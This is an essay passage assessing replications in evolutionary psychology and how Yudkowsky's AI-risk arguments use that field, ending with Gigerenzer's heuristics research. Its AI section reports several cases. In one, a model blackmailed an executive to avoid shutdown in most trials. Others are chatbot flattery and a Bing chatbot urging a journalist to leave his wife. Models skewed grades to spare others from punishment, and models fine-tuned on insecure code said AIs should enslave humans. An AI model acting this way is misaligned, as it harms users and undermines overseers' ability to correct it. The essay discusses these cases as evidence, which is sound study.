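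Other explanations remain. Ken Manktelow and David Over reported in 1990 that people also did well with a rule that anyone clearing up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves, even though someone who breaks it takes a risk but cheats nobody. Cosmides and her colleagues replied that a separate mechanism handles hazards. They had some evidence for this, though it came from a single patient, a man with brain damage whom Valerie Stone and colleagues described in 2002. He solved 70% of problems about precautions but only 39% of those about social exchange, a striking difference given that people without brain damage did about equally well on both.

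The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the two kinds of problem are different tasks, because the subject takes a social rule as given and looks for people who break it, but has to find out whether a factual rule is true. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto showed in 1995 that more than half of subjects could solve some factual versions too, if the story made the case of P without Q seem worth looking for.

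In 2010 Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby kept the type of rule constant and changed the possible rule-breakers. Fewer subjects solved the task when the rule-breakers would gain nothing or could only break the rule by accident. This is better evidence for a mechanism tuned to cheating, because a general ability to reason about permission should work equally well in every version. But people may also have learned to find deliberate, profitable cheating more relevant. The effect of social rules on the task is among the most repeatable in research on reasoning, but researchers still dispute whether it comes from an evolved module. The verdict is therefore "holds but means something narrower".

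### Stories about the past

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published the classic objection to this kind of reasoning in 1979. They compared traits to spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces between arches that support a dome. Any dome on arches leaves such spaces, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists assumed every trait was an adaptation and made up a new story about its purpose whenever the previous one failed.

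Confer and colleagues replied that evolutionary hypotheses make predictions, and that some have failed. One hypothesis was that genes for male homosexuality survive because gay men help their relatives raise children. In 2001 David Bobrow and Michael Bailey found that American gay men were no more generous to their families than heterosexual men were.

Evolutionary reasoning can also lead to experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. James Nairne and colleagues reasoned that memory evolved partly to help people survive, and in 2007 they asked people to rate words by how useful the things they named would be to someone stranded in a grassland. People remembered these words better than words they had rated in other ways, and many later studies have found the same. Other psychologists think the grassland task leads people to come up with many uses for each object, which would help them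 remember the words however memory evolved.

A successful prediction favours an evolutionary explanation only to the extent that rival explanations would have predicted something else. The usual weakness of tests of evolutionary explanations is that a psychologist who rejects the evolutionary account would also have expected the result, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between that account and its rivals. Gould and Lewontin's objection is therefore a fair criticism of some research in the field, but not all of it.

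### How specialised the brain is

David Buller extended his criticism in his book *Adapting Minds* (2005). He accepted that the adult brain has specialised parts but doubted that genes specify what each part is for. He compared the brain to the immune system, which makes antibodies suited to particular germs although no one inherits a separate design for each germ. Evolution may similarly have given the brain a way to develop specialised circuits in response to experience.

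There is good evidence that experience can give brain areas specialized functions. In people who have been blind since early childhood, parts of the brain that normally process vision become active when they read braille. Literate adults also have an area that responds strongly to written words, and writing is far too recent for natural selection to have produced a module for it.

Defenders answer that critics misunderstand what a module is. In *What Does PZ Myers Despise?*, a post on a University of Pennsylvania blog, the psychologist Robert Kurzban objected to a critic's phrase "site for a specific adaptation". He uses "module" to mean a process with a specialised function, which need not occupy one spot in the brain. This definition makes modules easier to defend, but it also makes finding one less informative. Reading is a specialised process too, so specialisation alone doesn't show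 that a process evolved for its present use.

### The matching problem

Subrena Smith, a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, argued in ProSocial World (2020) that evolutionary psychology has a "matching problem" at its core that nobody can solve. To explain present behaviour by evolution, researchers must match a mechanism in living people with one in their ancestors.

An evolutionary explanation of cheater detection would need evidence that people today have a mechanism for finding cheaters, that their distant ancestors had the same one, that natural selection favoured it because it found cheaters, and that people today inherited it. Experiments like Cosmides's can support only the first claim. Thoughts leave no fossils, and an ancestor who avoided cheats might have learned to do so with a general intelligence. Smith concluded that true evolutionary explanations of present human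 behaviour are out of reach.

Maung's *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* applies the same argument to mental disorders. Some psychiatrists suggest, for example, that a disorder arises because an evolved mechanism no longer suits its environment. That explanation also requires knowing what the mechanism was and what it used to do.

The biologist Jerry Coyne called Smith's argument a "bold claim" in Why Evolution Is True's *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), and said it had pleased people who already thought the field worthless. ProSocial World, which had carried Smith's summary, published a more specific reply. *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?* points out that a hypothesis nobody can test may still be true. Smith seemed to favour the view that humans evolved a mostly general-purpose learning system, which is also a claim about ancestral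 minds.

This reply shows that Smith hasn't refuted evolutionary explanations, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, which studies of other species sometimes can. In the late 1980s, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys videos edited so that other monkeys seemed to react with fear to toy snakes or to flowers. The monkeys who watched learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers, though they had no previous experience of either. Humans also learn to fear snakes easily, and the simplest explanation is that both species inherited the tendency from a common ancestor.

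Such comparisons work best for abilities that humans share with other animals, and help much less with reasoning about tattoos and cassava. The matching problem is therefore better understood as a demand for evidence, which only some hypotheses can meet, than as proof that the whole field is impossible.

### What men and women say they want

In *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ*, Hagen (2004) calls the foundations of the field extremely robust but considers particular hypotheses about mate preferences or cheater detection "more debatable". A failed replication therefore counts against one hypothesis without discrediting the method. Successful replications don't answer Smith's criticism, however.

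A claim about human nature also needs evidence from more than one kind of society. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out in 2010 that 96% of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. Some evolutionary psychologists have tried to sample more widely. Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave the selection task to the Shuar of Ecuador, who live by hunting and gardening, and reported in 2002 that the Shuar detected cheaters about as well as Harvard students did.

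The field's best cross-cultural evidence is on mate preferences. In 1989 David Buss published a survey of 10,047 people in 37 cultures. He had predicted that women would care more about a partner's resources, because pregnancy and nursing are so demanding for them, and that men would care more about youth and looks as signs of fertility. In all 37 samples, men preferred a younger wife, by an average of 2.7 years, and women preferred an older husband. In 36 of the samples, women rated good financial prospects significantly higher than men did.

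Kathryn Walter and colleagues repeated the test with 14,399 people in 45 countries and published the results in 2020. Men again gave more weight to looks and youth, and women to money and older age. The verdict on these stated preferences is "holds".

The cause of these sex differences is less certain. Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood argued in 1999 that women want richer husbands because most societies give them less access to money of their own, and that the differences should shrink as the sexes become more equal. Walter's team found that the age gap between partners was smaller in more equal countries, but did not reliably find this pattern for other preferences. This is some evidence against Eagly and Wood's explanation, although no country in the study had complete equality.

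People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to whom they like. In 2014 Paul Eastwick and colleagues combined studies of how people evaluated partners and others they had met. For both sexes, romantic interest had a correlation of about 0.4 with good looks and about 0.1 with earning prospects. If natural selection shaped how people choose mates, these choices should matter more than answers to a questionnaire.

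### Preferences over the menstrual cycle

Some evolutionary psychologists made a related prediction that did much worse. They proposed that women would prefer more masculine men on the days when they could conceive, because masculinity might be a sign of good genes, and would care more about a reliable partner at other times. In 1999 Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues reported in *Nature* that women did prefer more masculine faces in the fertile phase, and dozens of studies of faces, voices, bodies and behaviour followed.

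Many of these studies were small and compared different women instead of following the same women over time. Researchers often estimated the fertile days by counting from a woman's last period, which is inaccurate. They could also define the fertile window in many ways, which made false positives more likely. Two meta-analyses in 2014 reached opposite conclusions from much the same literature.

Studies with better methods settled most of the argument. Benedict Jones and colleagues tested 584 women repeatedly, measured hormones in their saliva, and reported in 2018 that they had found no compelling evidence that preferences for masculine faces changed with hormone levels. Julia Stern, Tanja Gerlach and Lars Penke followed 157 women and used hormone tests to check when they ovulated. They reported in 2020 that preferences for men's behaviour did not shift either. The verdict on shifts in preference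 for masculine men is "failed". Women's general sexual desire does seem to rise around ovulation, but that is a different and less surprising claim.

The contrast with the surveys has little to do with evolutionary theory, since both predictions came from the same kind of reasoning. Buss measured a fairly large difference in big samples with simple questions, while the early cycle researchers looked for a subtle change in small samples with a flexible analysis. The replication crisis showed that findings of the second kind are generally less likely to replicate.

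### Faces and emotions

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 AI chapter that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with "the same facial expressions". The psychologist Paul Ekman had done the main research behind this claim. In the late 1960s he and Wallace Friesen visited the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and selected those who had seen little or nothing of Western films or magazines. They told 189 adults a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and asked them to pick the matching face from three photographs.

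The Fore chose the expected face for happiness 92% of the time and for anger 84%, when guessing would have given 33%. They had more trouble with fear. When one of the other photographs showed surprise, only 43% picked the frightened face.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues with differing views on emotion reviewed the wider evidence in 2019. They agreed that people match posed faces to emotions better than chance, but noted that the usual method helps by giving people a short list of answers, which lets them rule out the wrong ones. When people describe or sort faces freely, agreement across cultures is much weaker. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, tended to interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Westerners call it fearful.

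The larger problem is that photograph-matching tests provide little evidence of the expressions people make in everyday life. Barrett's team concluded that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. A scowl is therefore weak evidence of anger, even within one culture.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that facial expressions are partly universal. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. In every region of the world, sixteen types of expression, including those people associate with amusement or awe, tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks. They trained the program on judgements by English-speaking raters in India, so the study can show that similar-looking faces occur in similar settings,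 but not what the people in the videos felt.

The finding holds, but in a narrower form. Some facial expressions are linked to the same emotions across cultures more often than chance would predict, but people do not show six emotions with six fixed expressions. Yudkowsky used the claim to illustrate how alike human minds are. Language or attachment to children would have been a safer example.

### The study of parental grief

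Yudkowsky's favourite experiment in the field concerns that attachment. In *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, a February 2009 essay from the Sequences, he praised a 1989 Canadian study of grief by Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang. He knew the study from Robert Wright's popular book *The Moral Animal*.

The study depends on reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. It rises through childhood because a baby may die before growing up. If half of all newborns survive to 15, and 15-year-olds will have four children on average, reproductive value is 2 at birth and 4 at 15. In a rich country where 99% survive and have two children each, it rises only from 1.98 to 2. In both cases it falls after adolescence, as people have fewer fertile years left.

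Crawford and colleagues asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died in a car accident and to say which death would cause a parent more grief. They used these comparisons to calculate a grief score for each of ten ages, from one day to 50 years. The scores correlated at 0.64 with reproductive value in modern Canada and at 0.92 with reproductive value among the !Kung, a people of southern Africa who had lived by hunting and gathering.

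Yudkowsky concluded that grief reflects the conditions in which it evolved. He argued that grieving parents are not calculating reproductive value, even unconsciously, because if they were, they would use Canadian figures. In his view, parents love their children for the children's own sake, and evolution explains only why such parents exist. Robin Hanson objected in the comments that this conclusion was hasty, since parents might respond to some signs of a child's prospects without having adjusted to modern birth and death rates.

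The correlation of 0.92 that Yudkowsky called "pretty strong evidence", citing 221 subjects, was calculated across ten ages, not across the subjects. A reader who looked up the paper counted 436 subjects, but more subjects would only make each grief score more precise, and there would still be ten points to compare. If those points are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 0.98 for the !Kung correlation of 0.92, and from 0.02 to 0.90 for the Canadian correlation of 0.64. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the !Kung curve to fit better than the Canadian one, and ten points are a weak basis for that.

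Even these intervals are too narrow, because the points aren't independent. Grief for a child of 17 will be close to grief for one of 20, and their reproductive values will be close too. Any two smooth curves that rise in childhood and fall in later life will correlate strongly, whatever their causes. A curve of how much promise people see in someone at each age might fit the grief data just as well. Crawford and colleagues also used figures from only one hunter-gatherer people, whose way of life may not have been typical of human ancestors.

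Yudkowsky admitted two of these weaknesses, that the study measured imagined grief and that the !Kung might be unusual. He thought imagined grief was the better measure because parents protect a child out of fear of losing it. That is a reasonable argument about parents, but many of the subjects were guessing how somebody else would feel.

No one seems to have published a direct replication, but studies of bereaved parents give a partial check. Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a Child Dies*, had already collected grief ratings from 263 bereaved parents. Wijngaards-de Meij, Stroebe and colleagues (2005), in *Couples at risk following the death of their child*, followed 219 couples for 20 months and found that the child's age was one of the main predictors of grief, along with the cause and unexpectedness of the death and the number of remaining children. Older children tend to have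 older parents, but according to *Risk Factors for Bereavement Outcome*, the child's age rather than the parents' predicts grief when researchers account for both.

A textbook from Lumen Learning cites John Archer's 1999 book on grief for the finding that parents' grief increases with the child's age until 17 and then declines. This is the same general shape as in the Canadian study, though Yudkowsky's essay puts the peak just before adolescence. None of these studies compared real grief with the two curves of reproductive value, so they can't show that the !Kung curve fits better. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that parents grow more attached to a child over the years and grieve less for one who has left home.

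The verdict is "not properly retested". Ordinary life better supports Yudkowsky's distinction between what evolution selected for and what people want. People who use contraception still want sex, and people who adopt still love their children, although neither sex with contraception nor raising an adopted child passes on their genes.

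## AI risk arguments that used evolutionary psychology

Yudkowsky's arguments about AI cite few experiments from evolutionary psychology, so the field's failed replications have little direct effect on them. They rely more on general claims about how the human mind evolved. Hardly any scientist disputes the most modest of these, that the brain is a product of natural selection. Other claims are stronger and more controversial: that the mind consists of many specialised modules, that all humans share one universal design, and that researchers know enough about the ancestral environment to explain the mind by it.

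### Why an AI would not punch back

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked readers to imagine punching an AI on the nose. A human would get angry and want to hit back, but a young AI might decide to stand somewhere else next time. To think of retaliating on its own, it would have to work out that the human meant to do damage and that people attack less often when they expect the victim to hit back. Yudkowsky made similar arguments about selfishness, resentment of low status, and flattering beliefs about oneself.

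| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Human motives such as vengefulness depend on particular machinery in the brain | Some innate machinery, but not hundreds of modules |
| 2. That machinery exists because it helped human ancestors reproduce | Natural selection, and a rough idea of ancestral life, such as that people lived in groups |
| 3. Complex machinery does not appear in a program by chance | Nothing about evolution |
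| 4. Developers will not put it there, deliberately or otherwise | A correct forecast of how people will build AI |
| Conclusion: an AI will lack these motives by default | |

This argument would still hold if the brain had only a dozen inborn drives and learned everything else, but not if vengefulness came entirely from upbringing, because an AI with a similar upbringing might then become vengeful too. Yudkowsky addressed this possibility in "Detached Lever Fallacy", a 2008 essay in the Sequences. He argued that kind parents tend to produce kind children only because children's brains evolved to respond to kindness, so raising an AI lovingly need not have the same effect.

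An AI without anger could still retaliate if doing so served its goals. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to cooperate with people while they were roughly its equals, but would lose that reason once it could wipe them out.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI would have no drive to dominate because it had not evolved by natural selection. The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* discusses this view and the criticism that it is falsely reassuring. The criticism is fair because power helps with most goals, so an AI could seek it without an evolved drive to dominate. By the same reasoning, an AI without evolved aggression would also lack evolved compassion.

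### Whether genes can specify what people want

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questioned how much of human motivation genes can specify. Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) compares the problem to programming an AI to value trees. The AI will form its concept of a tree during training, and nobody knows in advance where in its network that concept will be. Programmers therefore can't write code ahead of training that detects when the AI is thinking about trees. The same problem applies to genes and the concepts people learn, such as death. But genes can specify a circuit that takes input from the eyes and responds to cute faces, because the nerves from the eyes are in predictable places.

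Genes might be able to detect a thought if every brain stores a given concept in roughly the same place. Turner objected that people born blind have very differently organised brains, yet still care about others. He put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

Turner lists the belief that someone is running a scam among the thoughts that genes can't detect. If he is right, genes can't directly install the kind of cheater detector that Cosmides proposed, but they may produce one indirectly. One commenter on Turner's essay gave the example of imprinting, in which a simple innate circuit helps a young animal learn to recognise its mother. Another pointed out that bodies regulated hunger and other needs long before large brains existed, so genes could define goals by these bodily states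 and the brain could learn how to reach them.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, developed a detailed account of this kind in a 2022 series on brain-like AI. He thinks that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that steer the learning. For example, a crude innate detector might make a child flinch at anything that scuttles. The learning part comes to predict the flinch, and eventually just thinking of a spider is frightening, without the genome having to specify the concept "spider". A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and that an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

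Both accounts make a mind full of inherited modules less plausible, but neither refutes Yudkowsky's argument. Byrnes expects an AI that learned like a brain but lacked its innate social drives to be callous by default. Turner's view is more hopeful, because if simple rewards and a lot of learning are enough to produce human kindness, developers may be able to produce something similar without copying the brain. Since nobody has yet identified the circuits behind human kindness, it's hard to say how simple they are.

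### Putting oneself in its place

Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky suggested in his 2006 draft of the AI chapter that the artists found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her, without asking what an insect would find attractive.

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. People predict other minds partly by imagining themselves in the same situation | Nothing about evolution, since psychologists can test it on living people |
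| 2. This works on other humans because human minds are similar | Broad similarity, whether inherited or learned |
| 3. An AI's mind need not be similar to a human's | Nothing about evolution |
| Conclusion: predicting an AI this way is unreliable | |

Yudkowsky supported the second premise with a stronger claim he took from Tooby and Cosmides, that humans have a universal design. If an adaptation requires ten genes, and half the population has each gene independently, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have all ten, so natural selection has little chance to favour the combination. He concluded that complex adaptations must be universal within a species. But the calculation shows only that the genes must be common. If 95% of people had each gene, 60% would have the full set. The calculation also doesn't apply to abilities that people learn. The argument doesn't need the claim of universal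 design, because everyday experience shows that people are similar enough to predict one another fairly well.

A better example of the error is that some biologists once expected animals to limit their own breeding so that their group would not run out of food. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested selection between groups by repeatedly breeding from the laboratory populations of flour beetles that stayed smallest. The beetles became more cannibalistic, eating eggs and larvae. In "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" (2007), Yudkowsky argued that the biologists had expected restraint because they would have chosen that solution themselves.

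Yudkowsky also thought that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, because the range of possible minds is vast. The size of that range is weak evidence about the minds that people will build. Most possible sequences of letters are gibberish, but writers don't choose letters at random, so most books make sense.

### Natural selection as a warning about training

The third argument uses evolution as a precedent. In "Thou Art Godshatter" (2007), another essay in the Sequences, Yudkowsky contrasted the single standard of natural selection with the many things people value for their own sake.

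| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Natural selection favours traits that spread the genes behind them | Natural selection |
| 2. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food and sex with contraception | Natural selection, and a few safe facts about the past, such as that sugar was scarce |
| 3. AI training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter | Facts about machine learning |
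| Conclusion: training may produce an AI with goals its developers did not intend | |

The dispute over this argument is about whether AI training resembles natural selection. The argument doesn't depend on the mind being made of modules, on humans sharing a universal psychological design, or on detailed knowledge of the ancestral environment.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels as an example. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and it doesn't need to understand winter. Natural selection could produce this urge long before it could produce an animal able to plan for reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, which trains an AI by making many small changes that improve its score, also tends to find the first thing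 that works. They think this is probably why some chatbots flatter users even when the flattery feeds their delusions. A record of users' approval doesn't show whether an AI aims to help users or just to please them.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had already criticized the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope mainly argued against the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable while safety methods stop working, but he raised two objections that also apply to goals.

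Pope's first objection to the comparison with evolution is that natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by changing the genes that set up each brain's learning, whereas AI developers adjust the trained network itself. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection acts once. His second objection is that modern and ancestral people each learned from scratch in different surroundings, so the differences in their behaviour don't show how one trained system would act in a new situation. Pope compared learning from evolution to learning about car safety from a company that uses landmines as hubcaps.

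*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since the causes are never quite the same. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, defends the comparison by saying that evolution is the only known case of one optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

Pope's objections weaken any estimate of how far an AI's goals will depart from its training, but they don't rule out the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Developers trained chatbots directly, and the chatbots still flattered users. Such cases are now better evidence for their conclusion than contraception is, because they involve AI systems.

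Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* develops the idea using dogs, which people have made much friendlier than wolves. Like breeders, developers choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. They also have an advantage, because a language model can represent a concept such as human welfare, while a dog's genes can't. The essay doesn't treat dogs as proof of safety, because a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with ones it liked better.

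The philosopher William MacAskill added in 2025 that developers can test an AI in many situations, including ones they design to make it misbehave, and can partly examine its internal workings. Defenders of the book reply that some faults may appear only when an AI has a real opportunity to take power, which nobody can safely test. This reply is plausible, but it is about the limits of testing, and evolution provides no evidence for it.

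Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) instead objects that the argument would apply equally to human descendants, whose values will also change unpredictably. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, mainly objects that the argument is unfalsifiable. The three have a stake in the matter, since critics say their company Mechanize's work could destroy the world. The evolutionary precedent supports the claim that training *may* produce unintended goals. The book's claim that this would almost certainly lead to extinction needs much more support, including evidence that developers would fail to find and correct such goals in time.

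### Human-like behaviour in language models

Yudkowsky's early forecast of how people would build AI has held up less well than his claims about evolution. Language models learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of mostly human writing, and developers then train them further to act as assistants. The training text contains many descriptions of revenge, even though nobody gives the models an instinct for it.

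Yudkowsky wrote in a 2001 footnote that a "fairly stupid AI" might copy the idea of punching back from human literature, but that it might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of no longer loving it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

He was more confident that an AI would not rebel out of resentment, an idea he called "outright silly". *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, takes the idea more seriously. The paper treats the assistant as a character that the language model portrays, and suggests that if this character believes people have mistreated it, the model might portray it "as harboring resentment". Resentment could then affect what an AI does even without evolved machinery for it.

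Human-like words are weak evidence of a human-like motive. A system with a motive should pursue the same result by different means, and should keep pursuing it when its instructions or role change. Much of language models' human-like behaviour is less stable than that. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with a human and a machine for five minutes and then said which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a particular kind of person, but only 36% of the time without that role. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that later stages of training also reduce human-like behaviour.

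Models may also imitate what people have written about psychology rather than how people behave. In 2025 Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Its later ratings of Putin shifted towards the essay's position, and shifted further when it had seemingly been free to choose a side. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same pattern in people. But when 39 laboratories tested people in the study published in 2024, the freedom to refuse made no difference, so GPT-4o fit the theory better than the people did.

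Some experiments come closer to testing motives. In June 2025 Anthropic reported placing 16 models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut the AI down. The AI also learned from emails that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. It may have been imitating stories about threatened machines, or it may have reasoned that it could not finish its work if someone shut it down. As Yudkowsky's account of retaliation would suggest, the second explanation requires a goal but no survival instinct. The blackmail rate doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic had also deliberately left the models few other options.

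*Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes another Anthropic experiment, in which models graded transcripts. About 74% of grades were positive when a negative grade meant punishment for the transcript's author, compared with only 3% when a positive grade meant punishment. Something besides the quality of the work affected the grades. It looks like sympathy, but a learned habit of avoiding any answer linked to harm would produce the same results.

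Someone might have predicted the results of both experiments by asking what a person would do in the model's place. That method fails badly in other cases. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. Writing insecure code doesn't usually make people hostile in this way. Yudkowsky's warning about predicting an AI by imagining oneself in its place therefore still applies to language models, and may be harder to follow now that the method so often works.

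## Ecological rationality, the rival account of human judgment

A replication can show that people keep giving the same answer, but it can't show that the answer is wrong. Judging that requires a standard of good judgement, which researchers in the heuristics and biases programme often took from logic or probability theory. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, thinks this is often the wrong standard. He argues for ecological rationality, the view that a mental shortcut is good if it works well in the environment where people use it.

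### Simon's scissors

Gigerenzer built on the work of Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer, who argued in the 1950s that people rarely search for the best option and instead take the first one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A house seller, for example, may decide on a price and accept the first offer that meets it. Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because neither explains behaviour without the other.

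Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, people know every possible outcome and its probability, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, they can't list all the outcomes, as when a company launches a new product or a government plans a war. Ambiguity falls between the two: people know the outcomes but not the probabilities, as with a slot machine whose odds are secret. Gigerenzer accepts probability theory as a guide to risk and, with some additions, to ambiguity. He thinks that nobody can assign meaningful probabilities under uncertainty, and that a good shortcut may be the best tool available.

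### Guessing which city is larger

Suppose someone has to say whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a procedure called take-the-best, which begins with a simpler shortcut, recognition:

1. If only one of the cities is familiar, choose it. If neither is, guess.
2. If both are familiar, recall the most reliable clue to a city's size, such as whether it is the national capital.
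3. If one city is known to have that feature and the other is not, choose the first city and ignore all other information.
4. Otherwise, try the next most reliable clue. If none are left, guess.

A clue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when one city has the feature and the other doesn't. Having a football team in the top German league had a validity of 87%. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but only 2% of the pairs included the capital.

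Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. They simulated people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them, using nine clues. Averaged over these levels of knowledge, take-the-best chose correctly 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every clue and adds up the results, scored 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 facts for each pair. A version that tried the clues in random order still scored 64.7%, so the order mattered little.

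Recognition alone could be a surprisingly good guide to which of two cities was larger. In a pilot study of 26 Chicago students, the cities they recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else can use recognition on about half the pairs and must guess on the rest, scoring 65% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%). Someone who recognises every city and knows nothing else must always guess and scores 50%, so in this case knowing more names makes the answers worse. However, the simulation assumed that recognition stayed 80% reliable regardless of how many cities a person knew. Real people who learn a city's name also tend to learn something else about it.

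In this contest, regression's weights were set using the true populations, and take-the-best used the true order of the clues, so the contest did not test prediction. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a fairer contest in 1999 with 20 data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates. Each method learned from half the cases and then predicted the other half.

| Method | Clues looked up | Correct on cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
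|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting the clues in favour | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the cases it had seen best but predicted new ones worst, though only by three percentage points. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more flexible methods, including a neural network, and the flexible methods did better once they had learned from a large share of the cities. But the test included cities the methods had already seen. Gigerenzer and Brighton reported in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that take-the-best beat all these rivals when every test city was new.

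### Why a simple rule can predict better

The explanation comes from statistics, where bias has no connection with irrationality. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method could predict.

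Suppose the true average exam scores at two schools are 52 and 48, and students' scores within each school have a standard deviation of 12. A forecaster sees the scores of a few students from each school and must predict another student's score. A flexible rule uses a separate average for each school. It has no bias, and its variance is 144 divided by the number of students sampled per school. A simple rule pools all the students and predicts about 50 for everyone. On average, its prediction is 2 points away from each school's true average, so its squared bias is 4, but it averages twice as many scores, which halves the variance.

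| Students sampled per school | Rule | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate averages | 0 | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| 4 | One average | 4 | 18 | 144 | 166 |
| 100 | Separate averages | 0 | 1.4 | 144 | 145.4 |
| 100 | One average | 4 | 0.7 | 144 | 148.7 |

With 4 students per school, the biased rule predicts better. The two rules do equally well at 18 students per school, and above that the flexible rule predicts better. The biased rule's advantage also depends on the schools being similar. If their true averages were 60 and 40, its squared bias would be 100, and it would predict worse even with 4 students per school.

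Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how the clues depend on one another, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. But Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment with unrelated clues in which take-the-best did worse than a version that took the relationships between clues into account. They therefore claim only that simple rules are better in some environments, and that researchers should find out which.

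### The bias bias

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, accuses researchers of "the tendency to spot biases even when there are none". He argues that they may mistake random error for systematic error, as he thinks they did with estimates of rare causes of death, and may overlook how small samples behave.

His best example concerns basketball. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky found that players were no more likely to score after several hits than after several misses, and concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. But in a short series, chance alone makes hits look less common after a run of hits. Suppose someone flips a coin four times and records how often a flip that follows two heads in a row is also heads. Across all possible series that contain such a flip, the average is 42%, not 50%. A player who shoots equally well after hits and after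 misses is therefore doing better than chance predicts. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo corrected for this and found that the players were 11 percentage points more accurate after a run of hits.

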